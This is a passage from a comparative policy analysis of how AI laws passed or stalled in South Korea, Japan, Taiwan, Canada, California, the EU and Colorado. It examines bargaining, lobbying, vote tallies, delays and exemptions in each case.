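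The changes that have passed were less contentious. One, in force since July, directs public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and supports people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another requires government-funded projects to share their AI training data, Lee Kyung-tae reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). Both mostly extend the act's promotional side.

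In November the president's AI committee set a policy of amending existing laws before writing new ones, and of clarifying companies' duties before adding to them. It made exceptions for defence and for serious harms that existing law can't address. Kim (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* that members of the current Assembly had by then proposed 477 bills or amendments that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The near-unanimous vote of 2024 thus left many disagreements unresolved.

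### Japan's act without penalties

Japan already had a policy of guiding AI companies without binding them. The government had published voluntary guidelines for business and had led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced international principles for AI developers. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had said in a white paper that it wanted to use AI for economic growth, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In July 2024 the government formed a study group to consider next steps. Its interim report of February 2025 recommended promoting innovation while reducing risks, and White & Case notes that the act largely follows the report.

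The government could not pass the bill alone. In the October 2024 election, the Liberal Democrats and their partner Komeito won only 215 of the 465 seats in the lower house, 18 short of a majority. Any one of the three largest opposition parties could have supplied the missing votes.

Japan's lower house passed the bill in April 2025, and the upper house followed on 28 May. Three opposition parties voted for it in the upper house even though the coalition still had its own majority there. They were the Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). These parties and the coalition had together won 429 of the 465 lower-house seats, so only small parties were left to oppose the bill, and it passed by consensus.

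The government needed opposition votes in only one chamber but received them in both, so that need can't fully explain the support. The act's content is a more likely reason. Besides making reasonable efforts, companies must cooperate with the government, which can investigate serious incidents, give advice and publish the names of companies that misuse AI. The Japan Times reports that the act omits penalties to avoid discouraging technological development, and that existing criminal and copyright law will apply instead.

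Publishing a company's name may still have some effect. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the IAPP that Japanese regulators often treat penalties as a last resort, so legislators may have expected companies to follow official guidance anyway. Another analyst, Seth Hays, noted that the act lets the government develop stronger enforcement later.

Legislators who recorded doubts about the bill wanted more regulation. Committees in both chambers attached a resolution calling for stronger measures against deepfakes. Such resolutions do not bind the government, but they let members who wanted stricter rules say so and still vote for the bill.

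When the Diet voted, the act's promotional side was mainly promises. The act required the government to draw up a plan and secure funding, and the budget figures came later. In December 2025 the cabinet approved the first Basic AI Plan, and the government published guidelines on the appropriate use of AI. The draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year was 502.7 billion yen. About 91% of it would go toward strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI, including 387.3 billion yen for a model aimed at robots and other physical machines. AI governance would receive 1.1 billion yen, or 0.2%.

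That budget shows how much more weight the government gives to promotion than to safety, but legislators did not know these amounts when they voted, so the budget is not evidence that promotion won their support.

### The hypothesis outside Korea and Japan

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both paired safety rules with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster to support AI research. Each bill set up a group to design the cluster, but neither funded its construction. Newsom vetoed only SB 1047, so CalCompute can't explain why the bills' outcomes differed. Even with CalCompute, neither bill won the support of a majority of the Assembly Republicans who voted on it.

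CalCompute was a small benefit, however, because it was an unfunded plan for one computing cluster. A law with many grants and regional projects might have done better. CalCompute is mainly evidence against the simpler idea that a sponsor can make a safety bill popular by adding some industrial support.

SB 942, the California bill on identifying AI-generated content, is a greater problem for the hypothesis. It placed duties on AI companies and offered them no industrial support, yet it passed the Assembly with no votes against. Legislators can evidently reach consensus on AI rules without including industrial promotion.

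Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, while opposition parties held the majority and were in open conflict with the president's party. Much like Japan's act, it sets out principles, directs the government to support AI research and industry, and contains no penalties for companies. Its passage is weak evidence about whether promoting industry or imposing only weak duties makes bills easier to pass, because either could explain it.

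By contrast, the AI section of Canada's Bill C-27 would have placed duties on high-impact systems, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue, but offered the industry no funding. The bill died in a House of Commons committee when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. South Korea's legislators, who according to Park had taken the term "high-impact AI" from the bill, had passed their own act eleven days earlier.

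The contrast fits the bundling hypothesis, but it has other possible causes. C-27 also contained a large reform of privacy law, which gave members more to argue about, and Canada had a minority government. The bill never reached a final vote, so nobody can say how the parties would have divided on it. It also had both heavier fines and less promotion, so its failure fits the rival explanation equally well.

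### Promotion or weak duties

The rival explanation is that legislators agreed because the duties were weak. The table sets out both features for the bills discussed here.

| Bill | Industrial support | Duties on companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, combined bill of 2023 | Broad | Allow first, regulate later | Lapsed |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Broad | Broad duties, fines up to about $20,000 | Consensus |
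| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Broad | Reasonable efforts and cooperation, no fines | Consensus |
| Taiwan, AI Basic Act | Broad | Mostly principles, no fines | Enacted |
| Canada, Bill C-27 | None in its AI section | Broad duties, fines linked to revenue | Lapsed |
| California, SB 942 | None | Narrow duties to identify AI content, with fines | Consensus |
| California, SB 1047 | Unfunded cluster plan | Safety plans, audits and liability | Polarized, vetoed |
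| California, SB 53 | Unfunded cluster plan | Published safety practices and incident reports, fines up to $1 million | Polarized, signed |

Every bill that passed by consensus imposed weak or narrow duties, but one of them did not promote industry. In this small set of bills, weak or narrow duties therefore explain consensus better than industrial promotion does. The stated reasons for two decisions also directly support this explanation. Japan's government omitted penalties to avoid discouraging development, and the Korean subcommittee dropped the list of prohibited uses because companies objected. There is no similar record of a legislator in either country accepting the safety duties in return for an industrial cluster or a grant.

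South Korea's 2023 bill is the main evidence against the idea that weak duties are enough to get a bill passed. It promised to allow AI first and regulate it later, but civic groups and the human rights commission opposed it as too permissive, and it lapsed. The act that passed in 2024 was stricter in this respect.

Park reports that ministry officials informally implied that promotion had been their main aim, and that they needed the regulation to win over civic groups and progressive legislators. If so, the safety duties won votes for the promotion, which is the reverse of the bundling hypothesis. This evidence is secondhand and comes from a critic of the act, but it is consistent with the failure of the earlier bill.

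The duties had to be strong enough for legislators who wanted protection and light enough for those who worried about industry. The Assembly made this easier by voting before it had settled how large a model had to be for the safety duty to apply, or exactly which systems were high-impact. Members who wanted strict rules and members who wanted lenient ones could each expect the ministry to take their side.

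None of these bills combined generous industrial support with heavy penalties. A bill that did would be the best test of the bundling hypothesis, because if it passed easily, weak duties could not be the explanation.

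## Bargaining among many parties: the EU AI Act

Weak duties may explain the Korean and Japanese votes, but they can't explain the EU's, because the EU AI Act binds companies in 27 countries and its fines are far higher than South Korea's. The roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 523 of the 618 members who took part in the European Parliament's final vote supported the law. By then, governments, political groups and companies had bargained for almost three years and had removed or softened many of the parts they most disliked.

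### A proposal built on product-safety law

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021 and based it on the EU's approach to regulating products such as toys and lifts. Under that approach, the law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies write the technical details. A product that meets an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Companies usually check their own products before selling them, and national authorities can inspect the products afterwards.

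The proposal also sorted AI systems by risk, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. It banned some uses and classed others as high-risk, either because the system was part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine, or because it was used in a sensitive field. Companies had to be open about limited-risk systems, such as chatbots. Other systems faced no new duties.

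This structure left most AI systems alone, which probably limited the opposition. It also let legislators agree on requirements, such as good-quality training data, and leave standards bodies to work out later how a company would prove it had met them.

### The opening positions

National governments adopted their joint position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU (2022), their text excluded national security, defence and military uses from the act. It set lower caps on fines for small companies and start-ups, and it expanded regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under official supervision. The governments agreed that some of the duties for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details for a later decision.

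ChatGPT made it harder to put off regulating general-purpose AI. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes what followed in Parliament. In March 2023, the two members steering the bill, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead wrote separate duties for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which other companies can adapt to many tasks.

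Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Members had just rejected an EPP attempt to let police use live biometric tracking, according to The European Conservative.

The two institutions agreed more readily on loosening the high-risk category. Both wanted to exempt systems that fell in a sensitive field but posed little danger. The Commission proposed letting companies decide, under set conditions, whether their own systems qualified. Parliament's own lawyers warned that this gave companies too much discretion, and over a hundred civil society organisations opposed it, but negotiators accepted the principle in late October.

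### The foundation-model dispute

By October 2023, negotiators were discussing tiers of duties for foundation models. The top tier, for "very capable" models, might have included regular checks by independent auditors. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate that this tier would have covered about ten companies.

On 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), France and Germany asked the other governments to drop the plan, and Italy joined them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the IAPP that he would have put the act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" at that moment.

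The three governments then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to follow a code but would face no penalty at first for breaking it, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Binding rules would apply to companies that used the models in high-risk applications.

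The objection from France, Germany and Italy threatened the Act because they needed only one more government to block it in the Council. A law needs support from governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have nearly half the population, enough to keep a law below that threshold, but the treaties require at least four governments to block a law on population grounds.

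Two young companies building foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for the change, fearing that regulation would hold them back. Aleph Alpha argued that the law should cover applications, not models, and the German government adopted the same position. The company met with German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had said in 2022 that he wanted more regulation. By 2023, he was arguing that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

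The campaign group concludes that these two companies "tipped the scales". The timing and the meetings support that, but the governments also had their own reasons to protect the industry. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

Negotiators settled the dispute in December by agreeing on two tiers of rules, described in the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers of all general-purpose models (the final law's term for foundation models) must write technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack and report their energy efficiency.

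Under the EU act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the upper tier, which carries the heaviest duties. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 met that threshold when Parliament approved the act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so those duties did not yet apply to Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

The three governments had asked for self-regulation but got binding duties backed by fines. The act kept their codes in a weaker role, letting developers in the upper tier use a code of practice to show compliance until official standards exist. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, nevertheless called the final act "perfectly manageable for us".

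### Lobbying by US and European companies

Mistral and Aleph Alpha were small companies joining a campaign that the largest US technology companies had been running for years. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups from the start of 2023 to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory later put industry's share of the Commission meetings at 78% for 2023, lower than the 87% in its earlier count.

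The technology sector's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. These figures cover lobbying on all digital laws, so the amount spent on the AI Act is unknown.

Documents the campaign group obtained from the Swedish government show what the companies asked for. Meta sent governments 134 pages of proposed wording, in the same column format the negotiators used. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts checking foundation models. The US government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, and all three companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

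The companies won some of these points and lost others, so the number of meetings is a poor guide to the outcome. Parliament's summary of the deal doesn't mention the independent audits that negotiators had discussed in October. But the upper tier, the summaries of training data and the reporting on energy all stayed in the law. DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, complained that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned an approach based on how people use AI (Sawt Beirut).

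### Police cameras and defence

Foundation models caused the crisis in November, but most of the argument in the final talks was about security forces. Henning, citing a leaked Council text, reports in *The Member States' Wish List* that negotiators agreed on foundation models after the first sitting.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Police can use it in "real time", scanning a crowd as it passes, or "post", searching recorded video. Parliament wanted to ban real-time use and require a judge's approval for post use, while governments wanted more freedom to use both.

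| Issue | Parliament | Governments | December 2023 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban | Allow for listed police purposes | Allowed for listed purposes, with a judge's prior approval |
| Identification in recorded video | Require a judge's approval | Treat as high-risk and notify authorities | Only to find a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
| Sorting people by race, religion or politics | Ban, except with consent | Allow when linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban |
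| Emotion recognition | Near-complete ban | Ban only at work and in education | Ban only at work and in education |

Police may use live identification to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, and to find people suspected of crimes on a fixed list. The list includes environmental crime as well as murder, rape and armed robbery. Governments also obtained an urgency procedure that lets police deploy a high-risk system before it has passed its required checks, according to Agence Europe.

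The IAPP reported that France led the push for a broad defence exemption. The final text exempts military uses even when a private contractor carries them out. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the military exemption and the police exceptions as concessions Parliament made in exchange for others.

Parliament's negotiators differed in how strongly they resisted the governments' demands. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that Tudorache supported the demands for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the social democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain, which chaired the Council. Benifei, from the same group, opposed the demands. Party ties between the governments and Parliament thus helped the governments make their case.

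Negotiators also had a deadline, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) noted that a failure in December 2023 could have delayed the act until after the vote. The final round of talks lasted about 37 hours.

### Whose votes the concessions won

Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties. The act passed by consensus on 13 March 2024, with support from a majority of those voting in every group except The Left, the smallest. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against. In the two largest groups, 97% of the European People's Party and 99% of the social democrats voted yes. By contrast, the parties in California's Assembly were more than 60 percentage points apart on each of the state's frontier bills.

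No group in the European Parliament had a majority, and none could have stopped the act alone. If all 153 EPP members who voted yes had voted no, it would still have passed by 370 to 199. No official had a veto like Newsom's. Even France, Germany and Italy together ended up bargaining. EU ambassadors later endorsed the final text unanimously, according to a statement by the authors' rights body CISAC that accompanies the Council of the EU's *Council and Parliament strike a deal on the first rules for AI* (2023).

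The security exemptions won support mainly from governments. Parliament had passed a stricter text in June 2023 with 499 votes, before its negotiators made concessions on police and defence. The final version received only 24 more yes votes, although abstentions fell from 93 to 49. In the Council, governments had wanted the military exemption since 2022, and there is no sign that enough of them would have accepted a law without it.

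The evidence on small firms is weaker. The act includes sandboxes and real-world testing that favour them, which supporters emphasised. Tudorache said that the act "protects our SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), and Commissioner Thierry Breton called it a "launchpad" for start-ups in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). Helping small firms fitted the three governments' concern for national companies, but no source links these provisions to a particular vote.

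The staggered dates also made the act easier to accept, since most companies would have years to prepare. The bans applied after six months and the duties on general-purpose models after a year. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Nobody has documented a government or group that switched sides because of the timetable. The timetable's clearest effect was to leave time for a second round of bargaining before the most expensive duties began.

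### The delay of 2026

The second round started on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the act and postpone parts of it. The main stated reason was that the standards were not ready. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish them by April and then by August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they missed both dates. Without the standards, companies would have had to meet high-risk requirements with no official guide to what counted as compliance.

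Few members objected to a delay at first. Two parliamentary committees approved their version by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Talks with governments then stalled over how to regulate AI in industrial products. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed lighter rules for these products, and the German manufacturer Siemens wanted to end "double regulation" by the AI Act and older product laws. Benifei replied that removing all such products from the act would split it into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

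Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. They removed machinery from the act's direct requirements, a concession to business reported by VOV World, but stopped well short of the complete shift that Benifei had opposed. They also banned "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). The ban gave members who disliked the delay something to vote for, though there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

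The duties for AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The new regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have begun, according to Digital Policy Alert.

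Parliament was less united in this vote than in 2024, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions. The 2024 elections had changed Parliament's membership, and new far-right groups had replaced Identity and Democracy.

| Political group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
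|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Social democrats (centre-left) | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41–1–11 | – |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | – | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | – | 0–0–22 |
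| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Members without a group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| **Total** | **523–46–49** | **423–57–174** |

Most voting members of the third- and fourth-largest groups, the Patriots and the Conservatives, abstained on the omnibus and hardly any voted no, so the vote was neither consensual nor polarized. The four groups from the Greens to the EPP supplied 373 of the 423 yes votes, so the core of the 2024 majority stayed together without the right's support.

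French members' votes changed the most. In 2024, 65 of the 73 who voted supported the AI Act, but only 7 of 73 supported the omnibus, and 57 abstained. The Patriots refused to back the compromise, while French liberals and socialists largely abstained, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*. The abstainers did not necessarily agree with each other, since a member might abstain because the changes seem too weak or because they seem to go too far.

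Outside Parliament, companies that use AI had the most to gain. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that EU banks welcomed the extra time, though they still had to disclose their use of chatbots to customers from August 2026. Others wanted more. The law firm Linklaters thought the Commission's proposals were modest to begin with and that negotiators had watered them down. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only bought time.

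### What the 2024 vote settled

Raposo's description fits the high-risk rules. In 2024, members could support them without knowing exactly what compliance would involve. When the standards did not appear, the argument about cost resumed. Colorado's legislature also reopened its law before companies had to comply, though it went further.

The agreements on the two issues that nearly blocked the act in 2023 have proved more stable. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the omnibus kept the two tiers. The exceptions for police and defence were not part of the 2026 fight over industrial products. Negotiators had argued over the substance of both issues and written the result into the law, which left less to reopen.

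Some of the conflict over the AI Act still moved to the code of practice for general-purpose models. Large technology companies lobbied the Commission to weaken the code, according to two campaign groups cited in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026, so their willingness to accept the rules has been little tested.

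The high-risk rules could also face another delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards companies need, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If those are not ready well before December 2027, legislators will again have to decide whether to delay the rules, and the right in Parliament has already withdrawn most of its support.

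## Regulating many businesses at once: Colorado

Colorado's legislature, like the EU's, postponed its rules on high-risk AI before companies had to follow them, and less than nine months later it replaced them. One explanation is the number of organisations the original law covered. Frontier bills place duties on a few large developers, but SB 24-205 also placed them on the hospitals, banks, landlords, schools and employers that used AI to help make consequential decisions, so businesses in many industries had a reason to oppose it. South Korea's science ministry largely avoided this problem by interpreting the country's AI act so that most deployers have no duties.

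### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company followed the steps in the law, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

The text published by the Colorado General Assembly required developers to document how they had tested a system for discrimination and to publish a summary of how they managed the risk. They also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Deployers had to have a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments, tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, and let them appeal.

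The law applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. An AI output met this test if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome, so a program that ranked job applicants could count even if a manager made the final choice. The law excluded certain listed technologies, such as spreadsheets and calculators, unless they were themselves a substantial factor in such a decision. A business therefore had to examine how it made its decisions before it could rely on the exclusion.

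Even state agencies disagreed about what the law covered. When the bill passed, the legislature's analysts assumed it did not clearly apply to any existing state computer system. Software suppliers then added generative AI to ordinary office products, and agencies reached different conclusions about which of these products the law covered, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The state courts decided the law covered a system that scores the risk posed by people on probation. They asked for the equivalent of seven full-time staff to comply and received funding for half a position.

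### A shared draft and a reluctant signature

The bill began as part of a plan for several states to pass the same law. Its main sponsor, the Democrat Robert Rodriguez, worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led a group of legislators from many states. The two wrote identical bills that other states or Congress could copy.

Some companies the law would regulate liked the idea. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill originated in model legislation written by a human resources technology company. The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated Governor Polis on the new law and hoped other states would adopt the same approach.

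Most technology groups opposed the bill or wanted large changes. Rodriguez had already narrowed it by removing the original bill's duties on developers of general-purpose models and its requirement to label AI-generated content. The bill then covered fewer technologies, but the changes did little to reduce the burden on a bank or hospital because the duties on deployers remained.

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, then announced that he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead with his own bill, which meant Colorado would go first alone, although the Polis administration had asked him to set up a task force instead. The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22, with most Republicans and about six Democrats opposed, and the Senate passed it by 28 to 7. These details come from *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a site that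 belongs to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which wanted the law changed.

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he objected to its "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and urged them to improve it significantly before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because its start date, 1 February 2026, left time for changes. The delay probably helped the bill avoid a veto, but it also gave opponents almost two years to change the law before there was any evidence of how it worked.

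A week later, 16 organisations wrote to Polis to support his call for changes. They included TechNet and other technology groups, but also the Colorado Hospital Association, a telehealth group, advertisers and five associations of lenders or payment companies. In their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), they complained that the legislature had taken less than four weeks to pass the bill. During that time, Colorado businesses often had to follow the amendments in Connecticut to learn what would happen to their own bill a week or two later.

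On 13 June, less than a month after signing the bill, Polis promised in a joint letter with Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to rewrite it. Weiser's office had testified that the bill had too few safeguards. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) wrote that AI was ubiquitous in software used by "businesses of all sizes across all sectors", and that a broad definition of AI, combined with the duty to disclose information in advance, could impose very high costs on local companies. They proposed to focus the bill on developers of the riskiest systems instead of smaller companies that used AI inside software they had bought.

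This letter is the best evidence that the law's breadth caused its problems. The law's own sponsor co-wrote it almost two years before anyone challenged the law in court. But it attributed those problems to the cost of the duties as well as the number of businesses that had them.

### Two failed rewrites in 2025

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, a bill to loosen the law, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have exempted more small businesses from some of the rules, limited appeals and ended the duty to report risks to the state in advance.

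None of the nine witnesses at the 5 May hearing on SB25-318 supported the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Five opposed it, all representing the Colorado Technology Association or the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, another technology group and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. The state's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, was neutral.

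Businesses wanted different exceptions. TechNet wanted the law to apply in fewer cases, for instance only when no human reviewed the decision. The bankers worried that the bill didn't exempt systems that detect fraud. The AFL-CIO's lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, said that unions and their allies had already given businesses 90% of what they wanted, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025). The committee killed the bill at Rodriguez's request. "Both sides were not happy with the bill," he said, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025).

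Polis and other leading Democrats then asked legislators to postpone the law until January 2027. Supporters of the delay tried to add it to another bill, but Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, filibustered, and that bill died too, according to Government Technology.

Polis tried again in August, when he called legislators back for a special session, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Members introduced four competing AI bills, two of which would have repealed most or all of the law. Rodriguez's bill would have kept people's rights to know about an automated decision, receive an explanation and correct their data. It came out of negotiations among public interest groups, unions, schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses, according to EPIC (2025), a US privacy group that supported it. So many deployers were close to accepting a smaller set of duties.

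Large technology companies were not. Legislators thought they had a deal on Sunday 24 August, but it fell apart the next morning, mainly over joint and several liability. Under that rule, a person who suffered discrimination could recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer, regardless of how much each was to blame. Rodriguez had also removed protections that would have spared companies this liability in some circumstances, according to *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025). Rodriguez later withdrew the liability amendment, but too late to save the deal.

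The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together, but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". It also quotes Loren Furman, who leads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanking him for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". Furman's comment suggests businesses were less united behind the deal than Rodriguez implied.

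The legislature changed only the law's start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. Simon saw the result as proof that the law was resilient and predicted that a new deadline only months away would make large changes practically impossible.

The August session complicates the argument about breadth. In 2024, hospitals, lenders and technology companies had united against the law. A year later, many deployers were ready to settle, but a much smaller group of developers prevented a deal. A law covering only those developers could have faced the same dispute over liability.

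### The working group and the xAI lawsuit

In October 2025, Polis set up a working group of business, education, union and civil rights representatives, which met in private for five months. He announced on 17 March 2026 that the group had unanimously agreed on a framework for a new law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that even its members thought the proposal needed more work.

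The group settled the liability dispute by dividing responsibility according to fault. Under its plan, a developer would not be liable if a customer used its system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. Some companies and educational institutions had also warned that the 2024 law would force them to assign most of their staff to appeals, so the group proposed limiting appeals by providing human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

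In April, xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment right to free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case.

Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcement and filed a joint motion with xAI. The federal court then barred him from enforcing the law until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law during the case. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court's order also covered any replacement the legislature passed that session. Replacing the law therefore did not automatically end the case, although it removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

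### The two laws side by side

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The table compares the main features of the two laws.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
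| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Information for deployers | Uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination | Uses, limits, training data and instructions for human review |
| Notice that AI is involved in a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Explanation and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
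| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The new law applies when technology that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Advertising, fraud prevention and routine tasks such as scheduling do not count as consequential decisions.

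Several exemptions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) cover industries that complained in 2024. Hospitals and other organisations that must follow federal health privacy law are exempt from most duties unless they use AI in employment decisions. If they use AI to decide which patients get financial help, they must also explain those decisions. Lenders can meet the notice requirements with notices that federal credit law already requires, and payment companies benefit because the act excludes fraud prevention. The act treats insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms as complying, and schools can use their normal procedures for student records.

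If each industry had bargained over its own costs, the exemptions would be expected to follow this pattern, but a legislator could also have added them just to avoid duplicating other laws.

But the new law is still broad. It covers almost all the same kinds of decision as the old one, and it still applies to ordinary employers and landlords. It also protects applicants from outside Colorado when a company doing business there considers them for an opportunity in the state, which the old law didn't. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, so most members of both parties must have voted yes. Broad coverage alone therefore can't have made the first law divisive. The important difference is that the new law requires much less of each business it covers.

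### Why both parties accepted the replacement

Republicans got a law with fewer costs for business and a later start. A year earlier, the Republican senator Mark Baisley proposed postponing the 2024 law until 1 January 2027, but Democrats on the committee voted it down. Baisley and the Senate's Republican leader, Cleave Simpson, co-sponsored the replacement, which starts on that date.

The bill also reunited Democrats. Its co-sponsors included Titone, who had fought any delay, and Michael Carter, who had sponsored an industry-backed alternative in August. The first law was about to take effect and was being challenged in court, so Democrats who wanted strong rules had to compare the new bill with what might survive of the first law if the new bill failed.

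Businesses no longer had to prepare impact assessments or run formal risk programmes. Developers won protection from liability for uses they had not intended. Furman was particularly pleased with the agreement on liability and that the framework gave individuals no new right to sue.

The act also gives deployers some protection from developers. It voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's violations of state discrimination law, so a software seller can't use a contract to pass such costs on to its customers. The March framework, which business groups had agreed to, didn't restrict these terms and gave companies 90 days to correct violations. The final act cut that to 60.

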